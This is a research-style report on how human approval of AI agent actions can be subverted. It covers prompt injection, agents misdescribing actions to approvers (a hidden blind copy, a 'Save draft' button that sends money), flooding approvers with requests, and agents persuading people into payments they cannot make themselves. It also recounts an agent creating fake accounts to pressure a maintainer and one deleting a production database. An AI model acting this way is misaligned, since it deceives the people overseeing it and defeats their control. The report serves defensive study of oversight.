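# Persuasion, coordinated impersonation and fabricated consent as threats to human oversight of AI agents

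## What technical controls on AI agents check, and what they leave to people

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, define an AI agent as a large language model combined with ordinary software that calls and executes external tools. These tools can send messages, run code or make payments, for example. The model writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. For a payment, the arguments would be the account, the amount and a reference. The software then carries out the call. Between these two steps, a developer can place a technical intercept, a control that can block, pause or record an action before it happens.

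Many intercepts leave the final decision to a person, the approver, who allows or rejects the paused action. Approvers are one part of human oversight, which covers the ways people monitor, approve, correct or stop an AI system. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and found that all of them kept people involved in security.

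Anyone who wants a harmful action to go through can therefore attack the software or target the approver through persuasion, coordinated impersonation (several false or stolen identities run from one source) or synthesised consent (approval presented as coming from people who never gave it). The attacker may be an outside criminal, a dishonest colleague or the agent itself.

### Five intercepts and one payment

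Suppose a manufacturer gives an agent access to its mailbox, its accounts and a payment tool. An email arrives with an invoice for €18,400 from Northfield, a parts supplier the company has never paid, and the agent asks to pay it.

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which no tool call can do lasting harm. The agent works unwatched inside it, and a person judges only the finished result. *ScopeJudge* (2026), a paper on agents for security testing, notes that sandboxing is impractical where nobody can reproduce the real environment, as with a client's private systems. For the Northfield invoice, a sandbox could hold a copy of the accounts and let the agent prepare the payment, and software could confirm that the entries balance and that no money has moved. But the invoice stays unpaid until the payment is made outside the sandbox. Somebody also has to set correct limits on what the agent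 can reach. Wang and colleagues cite the Replit coding agent, which deleted a production database in July 2025 because its configuration let it write to live systems during a development task.

An allow-list names the tools or recipients that an agent may use and excludes the rest. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) recommends a strict version that removes unsafe tools from the agent's set altogether, because an agent cannot call an absent tool or argue for an exception. A list of approved payees establishes that the agent may pay existing suppliers. Northfield is a new supplier and is not on the list, so whoever is allowed to add names must still decide whether to approve it.

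Permission rules set conditions on an agent's tool calls. In Michael and Roesner's survey of 21 proposed systems, they range from a menu of "always", "once" and "never" to arbitrary programs that users write themselves. A rule can cap a payment, demand a purchase-order number and reject a malformed account number, but it cannot establish that Northfield delivered any parts. Wang and colleagues call decisions like this semantic. Even whether it is safe to delete all temporary files in a project folder depends on how the user works, and no list of forbidden commands includes that information.

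An automated monitor examines each call as it arrives. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes one that compares calls with 170 policy rules and seven known multi-step attack patterns, and refers ambiguous cases to a second language model acting as judge. Its rules gave the right verdict in 95.0% of the 300 scenarios in the developers' own benchmark. Such a monitor might detect that the invoice lists a different account from the one in an earlier email, or that the sender's address is unusual. An AI judge could also read the whole correspondence, but the agent would have read the same emails, and if somebody forged them, the judge would have only forged evidence to assess.

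The remaining control is the approval prompt. In *SemaClaw* (2026), the software pauses at the tool call and sends the user the tool's name, the proposed arguments and a rationale. *ClawGuard* (2026) queues ambiguous calls, and the agent waits until the user decides or a time limit runs out. A rejection or a timeout blocks the call, and an audit log records the outcome. With such a prompt, software can guarantee that no money goes to Northfield without approval. The finance manager who reads the prompt still has to judge whether Northfield exists, whether anybody ordered the parts and whether the price is reasonable.

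The wording of the approval prompt also needs protection, because in many coding agents the agent itself writes the summary that the person approves (Weng, 2026, *What You Approve Is What Executes*). Two remedies are a trusted display, in which separate software produces the description from the action itself, and binding, which makes the approval valid only for the exact action shown. Approvers who face many prompts also tend to look less closely at each one, which researchers call approval fatigue.

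A person does not always get an approval prompt before an agent acts. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", once approved the creation of an email draft by itself, and they found no way to prevent this except by blocking the tool. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works through a remote browser, gave them no way to set permissions. Wang and colleagues write that no deployed system relies on a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe. The two findings can be reconciled because Wang and colleagues counted which systems include some kind of human control, and a system can include one without using it for every action.

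### How far stricter checking gets

Better software can stop many prompt injection attacks, which plant instructions in material that an agent reads. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) built a test environment with 12 tools and 13 tasks, where 33 attack variants worked when no controls were in place. An allow-list of tools would have admitted 27 of these variants, simple checks on the arguments 18, and hardened checks 6. A monitor that tied each permission to the task at hand would have admitted one. They also tested this monitor with two small open-weights models. The models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of attack episodes, and the monitor let through 1.3% and 7.7%.

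The strictest monitor still missed false content inside permitted actions, such as an untrue report that the agent was allowed to write. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that more checking of arguments cannot reduce this remainder. In their simulation of a fully compromised model, it occurred in 23.1% of episodes, yet average harm was only 0.69 out of ten. That average is low largely because the scale rates the tool and ignores the content, so every false report scores three however much depends on it. A false report telling a finance manager that Northfield's parts have arrived could cost €18,400.

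Checks on single actions can also miss problems that arise from combining them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) shows that an action can be acceptable in isolation and still complete something the user forbade. For example, the manufacturer might allow the agent to add payees and to pay anyone on the list, without meaning to let it pay strangers. Approving each action separately cannot reveal that combination, but a reviewer could piece it together from a full log.

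### What a yes depends on

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the idea behind all these controls. One of its eight design principles for security, complete mediation, requires a check of authority on every access to every object. Its glossary defines a "prescript", which is close to an approval prompt, as a rule that a user must follow before gaining access. The rule creates an opportunity for human judgement about whether the access is needed. The paper also warns that a narrow focus on mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, may produce false confidence in the system as a whole.

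Complete mediation tests authority. When the finance manager approves the payment to Northfield, the test correctly succeeds because the manager has authority to approve it, but it does not check whether the manager has been misled. An intercept that asks a person for approval is only as reliable as that person's decision, which depends on what the person sees, believes and hears from others. Designers can control much of what the approver sees in the prompt, but far less of the social layer, the part of the system that works through people's beliefs, trust and decisions rather than through code. The manager's picture of Northfield comes from emails, a website, a phone call and a colleague's remark, few of which pass through the intercept.

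The security writer Bruce Schneier described this type of weakness long before AI agents existed. Crediting an essay by Martin Libicki on future warfare, Schneier (2000) divided attacks on networks into three waves: physical attacks on wires and electronics, syntactic attacks on flaws in software and protocols, and semantic attacks, which "target the way we, as humans, assign meaning to content." His main example was a forged email of 25 August 2000, apparently from the company Emulex, which reported that its chief executive had resigned and that it would restate its earnings. The distribution service Internet Wire posted it as a press release without verifying it. Emulex's share price fell from $113 to $43, and the company lost $2.54 billion in market value until the hoax came to light.

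Schneier concluded that digital signatures and authentication would not be enough, because the problem lies with people rather than the mathematics. The Emulex case only partly supports him. The email was forged, and a check on its origin would have stopped it. His argument is stronger when a correctly identified sender makes a false claim, since a signature proves who wrote a message, not whether it is true. Northfield, for example, can sign its invoice with a valid key. The Emulex case is also evidence against simply removing people from the process, because the investors who lost most had preprogrammed sell orders, which acted on the fall in price without any judgement.

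### Three routes to harm

Human oversight can fail in three ways while every intercept works as its designers intended.

The approver may say yes to a harmful action that the prompt describes truthfully. The finance manager sees the correct account, amount and name, and the payment that runs is the one on the screen. But Northfield is a shell company, and the manager approves the payment because a convincing message claimed that Northfield had supplied urgent parts. A trusted display and binding don't prevent this, because everything on the display is accurate.

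Controls on an agent's actions cannot block an act that a person is persuaded to do instead. Suppose a rule forbids an agent from paying new suppliers. The agent, or somebody writing through it, tells a manager that production will stop on Friday unless a new supplier is paid today, and the manager logs in to the bank and makes the transfer. The transfer does not appear in the log of the agent's payment tool. Tightening the agent's permissions may make this more likely, because an agent that cannot make a payment can still try to persuade a user to make it.

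The decision may also rest on people or consent that do not exist. A careful manager who doubts Northfield will ask around. Two of its other customers reply with praise, and a forwarded note shows that the head of operations has already agreed. If one person wrote all three messages, the manager's checking has made matters worse by giving a doubtful invoice apparent support. This can happen before an approval or a manual transfer, and it corrupts the step that should have caught the other errors.

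### Persuasion, manipulation, impersonation and invented consent

Persuasion is an attempt to change what people believe or decide by communicating with them, while leaving the choice to them. It can be honest and correct, as when an agent talks a reluctant manager into paying a genuine overdue bill. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) studies AI agents that try to win approval from other agents, and its distinctions also suit human approvers. It counts forceful or urgent argument, appeals to authority and flattery as persuasion. Coercion requires a threat of harm that the speaker would bring about, such as damage to the approver's standing or to a named colleague's career. A false claim is a statement that the source documents contradict, or a report of something, such as a prior approval, that would appear in the documents if it had happened but doesn't.

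Manipulation is influence that works through deception or by exploiting a weakness such as fear, tiredness or misplaced trust, rather than through reasons the person can weigh. The line between manipulation and persuasion is blurred. *Inter-Agent Influence* classes flattery as persuasion, but many people would consider it manipulative. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) treats manipulation by an AI system with its own goals as a separate class of threat, on the grounds that people are often the weakest link in security. An outsider can also take over an agent and turn it against its user. *Are You Sure?* (2026), which studied this with 303 participants, calls it agent-mediated deception.

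Coordinated impersonation is the use of several false or stolen identities, run from one source, that appear to be independent people. It is persuasive because the identities seem independent. If an honest supplier is four times as likely as a fraudulent one to have a good reference, three independent good references multiply the odds of honesty by 64. If one person wrote all three, they should multiply the odds by four at most, and a reader who cannot tell the difference will be far too confident that the supplier is honest. False identities are also getting easier to create. *Lessons from Moltbook*, a report by the Institute for Security and Technology, says that an account on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post to one another, could belong to a genuine agent, a hijacked one or a human in disguise. The site also exposed private messages and almost 35,000 owners' email addresses, which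 could help someone imitate people's contacts. In July 2026 an AI agent made fake accounts to put pressure on the maintainer of a real software project.

Synthesised consent is approval or public support that somebody attributes to people who did not give it. Unlike impersonation, which involves a false speaker, it involves a false decision. That decision may be attributed to a real person, like the head of operations in the Northfield case, who never heard of the invoice. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents, has a category for "approval and authority spoofing", in which an agent acts on a forged or merely implied authorisation. The same forgery can also deceive a human approver who reads that another department has signed off.

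### How threat models classify the problem

A threat model is a structured account of what a system's owner needs to protect, who might attack it and how. Most threat models for agent permissions leave out the person who gives permission. Of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed, six defined no threat model, and nearly all the others covered agents that go wrong through prompt injection or their own errors. The survey's table of adversaries also lists outside data sources, third-party tools and the agent's provider, but not somebody who deceives the person giving permission.

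Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, put the overseer at the centre. Writing mainly from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, they argue that human oversight creates a new attack surface, and they model it as if it were a computer application. They then search it for threats with STRIDE, a standard checklist of spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Their list of things to protect includes four conditions of effective oversight taken from earlier work:

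- epistemic access, a sufficient understanding of the AI system and of what an intervention would do;
- causal power, the ability to intervene with effect;
- self-control, command over one's own actions;
- fitting intentions, the motivation to do the job properly.

Attacks can be classified by the condition they damage. Coercing the finance manager damages self-control, bribery damages fitting intentions, and cutting the manager off from the system damages causal power. Ditz and colleagues also consider an agent that obtains an overseer's login and approves its own actions. Their analysis covers deception less well. It treats social engineering mainly as a way to steal credentials, and the threats to epistemic access it discusses concern knowledge of the AI system. A manager who understands the agent thoroughly and keeps the password safe can still be wrong about Northfield.

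The category closest to that mistake is Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09), the ninth item in the first Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, an open community that publishes lists of software security risks. OWASP (2025) drew on more than 100 experts for the list, which it released in December 2025. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the category as the use of people's over-trust in agents to manipulate them. The training company SecureFlag explains that such cases are hard to detect afterwards because the agent acts as a bad influence but the human performs the final audited action, so the logs record the user's approval. *OWASP ASI09*, by the security vendor PointGuard AI, gives invoice fraud through an AI assistant as an example and lists explicit human confirmation among the defences. But a manager who already believes the story about Northfield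 is likely to approve another confirmation request.

ASI09 concerns trust in the agent, so it fits the persuasive message about urgent parts better than it fits the two invented customers, whom the manager trusts because they seem unconnected to the agent. Dykstra's broader classification in *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) covers both. It separates attacks on intent, evidence, delegated authority and human comprehension. Dykstra writes that an attacker who shapes what people see, when they see it and how it is framed may influence the outcome "without directly defeating a single technical control." He also describes a mismatch between recorded approvals and meaningful human judgement. For example, the manufacturer's records would show a well-formed request, a yes from an authorised manager and a completed payment.

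## Showing the approver the action that will actually run

An approval prompt gives no protection if it describes one action and the software carries out another. If the agent writes that description, anyone who takes over the agent through prompt injection also controls what the approver reads. Weng cites Lies-in-the-Loop, a demonstration of this by the security company Checkmarx, in which the prompt looks harmless but a malicious command runs. The vendors Checkmarx notified classed the problem as outside their threat models.

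The approval may also fail to restrict what happens next. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security notices about faults of this kind that vendors had fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something beyond what the approval named, displayed or recorded. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after a script, a setting or a policy had changed. Because the collection includes only such faults, it shows that they reach released products but not how common they are.

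In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited ten software toolkits for building agents. In four of the eight cases where they could measure the link between approval and execution, somebody other than the approver could change the action after it was approved. They also tested a form-based prompt in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both ran once accepted. The protocol's specification already directs developers to avoid this type of prompt for sensitive requests, but they can still use it.

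### What you see is what you sign

The remedy comes from digital signatures. A digital signature lets anyone check that the holder of a secret key endorsed a particular file. But the signer reads a screen, not the bits being signed, so if malicious software controls the screen, a person can read one contract and sign another. Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* credits two of the company's own cryptographers, Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen, with naming the missing property "what you see is what you sign" in 1998.

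On an ordinary computer, it is hard to guarantee that "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS). *Robust WYSIWYS* (Josang and Alfayyadh, 2008) argues that signing on a general-purpose machine is in principle untrustworthy, because it is extremely difficult to establish that nobody has tampered with the machine. The paper's own method worked directly only for plain text. *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* (Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues) goes further and calls the phrase intrinsically wrong, since a signer sees only one possible representation of the bits. Software always has to translate the bits into that representation, so security depends on who controls that software. Banks and makers of hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to cryptocurrency, move the translation and the screen into a separate component that the computer cannot alter.

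*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) contains a similar rule for remote electronic payments, called dynamic linking. The payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and must generate an authentication code specific to both. Any change to either invalidates the code. The provider must also protect the information on the payer's screen throughout the process, and may accept each code only once. A code for paying €18,400 to Northfield therefore cannot release €81,400 or send the money to a different company. The code remains valid even if a fraudster has talked the payer into making the transfer.

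### Consent Integrity

Weng adapts the signature rule to AI agents under the name Consent Integrity. A system has this property if it meets four conditions for every consequential action:

- Truthful rendering: trusted software produces the description from the action itself, and never from the agent's account of it.
- Faithfulness: the description includes the facts that matter for security, such as network destinations, access to passwords, irreversible deletion and changes outside the agent's workspace, even if someone has disguised them.
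- Trusted path: the description reaches the person, and the answer comes back, through a channel that the agent cannot draw on, cover up or answer by itself.
- Binding to execution: consent to one action cannot release a different one.

Weng's design places a separate program, the mediator, between the agent and the computer. It intercepts every command, file change and network request, which requires a sandbox that closes off all other routes. It decodes each action by removing filler, undoing any encoding and reading the scripts that the command would run. The approver sees the resulting facts, with the agent's summary marked as untrusted. In Weng's worked example, the agent describes a command as "Apply the recommended editor settings", while the mediator shows that it runs code fetched from the internet. The mediator stores each approval with a hash of the action, a short fingerprint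 that changes if any part of the action changes, and runs the action only if its hash still matches.

Decoding is harder for an agent than for a hardware wallet. A cryptocurrency transaction is a short record of who pays whom, which a person can read after a little translation, but an agent's action may start a program that could do almost anything. No decoder can explain every program, so Weng guarantees only that the mediator reports every security fact it can extract and marks as uninspectable anything it cannot classify, so that it never presents an unexplained action as safe.

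### The cost of admitting ignorance

Weng built the decoding, the description and the binding in about 500 lines of code, but assumed the interception and the trusted path. Weng then tested the prototype on 1,330 known abuses of ordinary computer programs from a catalogue maintained by an outside community. It let 10.0% through without a warning, named a specific danger for 405, and marked the other 792 as uninspectable. For about two thirds of the abuses it caught, the approver would have learned only that the software could not explain the command.

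Every silent pass involved a program on the mediator's trust list, which names the programs that may run without a prompt if nothing about them looks dangerous. A shorter list would catch more abuses but interrupt more legitimate work. To measure the interruptions, Weng ran the same prototype on 28,798 examples of normal commands. It marked 87.0% of them uninspectable, mostly because the program was missing from the trust list. Weng concludes that designers can adjust this trade-off but not eliminate it if the mediator only inspects commands before they run.

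The 87.0% figure probably overstates the daily burden, because the examples cover 6,503 tools and count rare and common ones equally, whereas most developers use a small set of tools repeatedly. Even at a much lower rate, the extra prompts would add to approval fatigue. Michael and Roesner found that four of the five commercial agents they tested already relied on frequent approval prompts at least some of the time.

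Running commands first to see what they do can reduce the number left unexplained. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command to clean up and rebuild a project, which deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another because its effect depends on a file it calls. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox, records its effects and gives an approver a short report. If the approver refuses, Caper restores the earlier state.

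Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool hid a harmful function, and on 102 matching tasks with the same request and command but a harmless tool. When the approver, a language model, had only the conversation and the command, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm and it blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. With the report of observed effects, harm fell to 7.8% and blocking of harmless tasks to 1.0%. On a separate set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper and in at least 14.8% with each of six existing systems.

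A trial run helps only when software can reverse the effects. Nobody can recall a sent email, so Caper cuts the sandbox off from the network and reports attempts to connect. A trial run of the Northfield payment would show that the agent tried to contact the bank, which the manager already knew. Malicious code might also detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful until it runs outside, and Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt this way.

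*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, a system that compares the lasting changes an action has made with what was approved. It does this before making the changes final or letting the next step begin. For example, it could catch an unapproved notification left behind by an approved database update. In tests on 206 business tasks, it prevented every incorrect change and preserved every correct run.

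### The extra recipient

Kodathala and colleagues use an example email to show how much it matters where a description of an action comes from. A user asks an agent to send a weekly report to their boss. An attacker controls the agent, which adds a blind copy to an outside address. The agent then describes the action as sending the report to the boss, with the right file name and subject line. Everything in that description is true, but it leaves out the blind copy.

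Their defence, Agent Step-Up, works as follows:

1. The agent sends the proposed email to a gateway, a program on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach into.
2. The gateway puts the email into a standard form that includes every argument, and calculates its fingerprint.
3. It builds an approval card from that form. The title names both addresses, a risk note counts two recipients, and the agent's explanation appears in a box marked untrusted.
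4. The user approves on a phone, which signs the fingerprint with a passkey, a secret key stored on the device.
5. The gateway sends its own stored copy of the email. If the agent resubmits the request with different contents, nothing goes out.

The researchers showed both versions to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the email when they read the agent's description and refused it when they read the card.

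In a larger test, Kodathala and colleagues used 609 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark. The agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting approval for the attacker's. The attack success rate was 54% when the card showed the agent's own description and 3% with the trusted card. The remaining successes were all actions that the policy allowed without approval. The approver was a program that compared the whole card with the user's task, so it never missed a discrepancy shown there. The researchers call it an upper bound on what a person could do.

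They also simulated an approver who believes the agent's explanation whenever it is on screen. The trusted card made no difference for that approver, and attacks still succeeded at a rate of 0.54. Removing the explanation from the card reduced the rate to 0.05. The language models, by contrast, decided almost identically with and without the explanation. Neither Weng nor Kodathala and colleagues tested people, so we don't know which of the two simulated approvers a finance manager would resemble.

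Across 23 attacks, the 15 models caught 30% from the agent's descriptions and 98% from the trusted cards. In some cases the models couldn't have told an attack from a harmless request by its description, because the two descriptions were identical. The models refused none of the harmless requests when they read the agent's descriptions, but 16% when they read the cards. Most of these refusals happened because the researchers had used placeholder text instead of real messages, and the models objected to sending it. Without those cases the rate would have been about 2%.

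The extra recipient also shows why the payment rule is too narrow for agents in general. A display limited to payee and amount would leave out an email's subject, text and additional recipients. In one comparison, the agent described its actions honestly and the simulated approver sometimes missed details. Under those conditions, the limited display let through 20% of attacks, while the full card let through 6%.

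### The same idea in a web browser

In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a trusted display into a working browser that an AI agent operates. In one of their scenarios, a button labelled "Save draft" transfers 5,000 to a stranger. A prompt that copies the label asks the user to approve saving a draft. Their card instead shows the recipient and amount from the form the browser is about to submit. It appears in the browser's own frame, where the web page cannot alter it. Just before submitting the form, the browser compares both values with the approved ones and stops if either has changed.

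A test of the card used 24 scenarios, again with a simulated approver. Attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without the card, depending on the language model, and never with it. The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks.

The card also shows whether the recipient and amount came from the user's instruction or from the web page, and raises the risk level if the user never mentioned them. This could help if the manager had asked the agent only to process the day's invoices, because the card would flag Northfield's account as unfamiliar and from outside the instruction. But if a false story about urgent parts had already persuaded the manager to type an instruction with Northfield's account and the amount, the card would label both as coming from the manager and show a lower risk. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could deceive the user this way, and leave it outside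 their threat model.

### What binding settles, and what repeated requests can still do

Binding performed more consistently than the display in the tests of Agent Step-Up. Kodathala and colleagues tried four techniques that exploit an approval after a person has given it, such as changing the contents or using the approval twice. All four succeeded every time when the approval did not name the exact action, and none succeeded against Agent Step-Up. The researchers also used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols mathematically, to prove that an approved action is the one that runs and runs only once. The proof that the person approved that action rests on three assumptions:

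- the person decides from the trusted part of the card;
- only the owner of the phone can register its first key;
- the page showing the card is honest.

When the researchers removed any one of these, Tamarin found an attack.

The phone itself made no measurable difference. A trusted card on the agent's own computer gave the same protection in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed for an unrelated reason. However, none of the experiments let the attacker control that computer's display, which is when a separate device should help.

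An agent can also send one request after another until the approver makes a mistake. Without limits, this flooding succeeded every time against a simulated approver who sometimes overlooked details. Agent Step-Up allows one open request at a time, restricts the number per minute and locks the agent out after three refusals. With these limits, flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. The exact rate depends on an assumption about how often the simulated approver misses something, but a persistent agent has some chance against any approver who sometimes errs. None of the seven toolkits in which flooding could be measured limited it.

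### Showing the result of a whole workflow

A trusted display of one action cannot reveal a harmful combination of several actions. In the main example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, an agent must reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. Several steps later, the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name in the request are all acceptable.

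The paper proposes consequence-oriented approval, which describes what the pending action would complete. Its interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact action. It then states the combined effect in plain words: the attachment contains material from the raw invoice rows, and sending it would transfer that material to the auditor. Each statement links to the recorded events behind it. A monitor builds this history from the agent's actual tool calls and tracks which files came from which sources.

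Unlike the studies of trusted displays, this study tested people. Eighty volunteers each used one of four interfaces to make 12 decisions, half of which were about unsafe requests.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
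| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, original restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The second interface is closest to a trusted display of a single action, but people using it still approved 43.3% of the unsafe requests. Two thirds of the unsafe requests were dangerous only because of earlier steps, so the exact details of the requested action could not have revealed the problem. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether organising that information around consequences helped further. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log (95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher).

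The ledger did not help when the violation depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the ledger. The study also gave them correct statements of the consequences, which a real monitor would have to infer. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it misses one, the approver may see a reassuring summary that carries the authority of a security tool, which encourages automation bias.

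### True descriptions of harmful actions

Weng explicitly leaves open whether people understand an accurate description. Like a hardware wallet, the mediator guarantees that the display matches the action, but only a study with human participants could show how approvers interpret it. The ledger study provides some evidence, since people using the best of its four interfaces still answered almost one in five comprehension questions incorrectly.

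Kodathala and colleagues exclude a different case, in which a person understands the action they approve, but the action is harmful, as with the finance manager and the Northfield payment. They say that independent approval tied to the exact action is necessary but not sufficient. Their card would add a warning that the manufacturer has never paid Northfield before, but a manager who believes the story about urgent parts would expect that warning for a new supplier and approve the payment.

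## How well people review what agents ask to do

A trusted display shows the approver accurate facts about a pending action, but the approver still has to read and judge them. In experiments where nobody lied to the approvers, they let through a large share of the actions they should have stopped.

One cause of poor review is approval fatigue, which builds up over many requests. Another is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which can affect even the first request.

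Both ideas come from human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) linked automation bias to complacency and, according to *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, saw a lack of attention as central to both. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines complacency as monitoring an automated system less often than one should, with failures as a result. Researchers have observed it in experts as well as novices, and it is more likely when the system is highly reliable. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes an extreme case,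 in which operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of any error. If the same holds for agents, approvers will become less likely to notice a bad request as bad requests become rarer.

Some users respond to the workload by turning the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effects, so the user could not have made an informed decision. Because the reports cover only problems, they don't show how often review works.

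### A simulated day of approvals

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people in the United States who do not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were part of its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Every prompt described the action accurately in plain language.

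One group of 34 people decided on every action. They saw 238 overreaching requests in total and approved 96 (40.3%). That rate depends partly on what counts as overreach. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside its task but would be welcome to many people. Without that action, the rate falls to 32%. But 12 of the 34 let the assistant read their private messages.

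In a second group, an AI model screened the actions first. It let eight harmless ones run and passed the user the other ten, including all seven that overreached. A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Design | Prompts per person | Overreaching requests approved when shown | All overreaching actions blocked | Time per person |
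|---|---|---|---|---|
| User decides every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 60% | 142 s |
| AI model screens first | 10.0 | 46.1% | 54% | 120 s |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 40% | 129 s |

Letting people write their own rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between the rules and the AI screening was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some people directly into the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar in the original sample.

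The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching requests they saw. Every action in the private-information category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything legitimate, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". Participants also approved 24 of the 56 requests for actions that they had said, before the exercise, the assistant should never take.

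It is unclear why people with rules approved more. They saw only the kinds of action they had asked to see, so the comparison between groups is imperfect. Writing rules may have made them feel that the system had already filtered out the dangerous requests, but the study did not test this. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

Participants made decisions for about two minutes with no real money at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own accounts. The exercise was also too short for much fatigue to build up, so the 40.3% rate applies better to approvers who are still fairly fresh.

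### Confident reviewers and silent defects

Expertise and extra time help reviewers, but less than one might hope. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its work without checking it carefully. One explained, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they noticed a lapse only after something had visibly gone wrong.

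The researchers then gave 36 programmers six short tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, in two it had an error that made the supplied tests fail, and in the other two it had a silent defect, an error the tests did not catch. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. The success rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall figure means little outside this experiment. The confidence ratings are more worrying, since someone who feels sure has no reason to ask for help.

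Participants went beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 tasks the extra checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again. One task asked for a program to total a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would expose this, because the balance should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise what it meant. A finance manager could likewise miss a problem with the Northfield invoice by checking the arithmetic and the account number without asking the warehouse whether any parts had arrived.

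Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. Seeing the agent fail seemed to make people more careful for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases involved only six people, so it is uncertain how quickly the effect fades.

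### Following the agent's path

Agents often show their users a record of the steps they took. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well such records help people find mistakes. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, using a web-browsing agent.

In the first, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common fault, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed this, but none of them reached the correct figure.

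The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed between displays. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. A sensible sequence of steps can still include a badly executed one, and the flowchart showed the order of the steps more clearly than how well the agent had carried them out.

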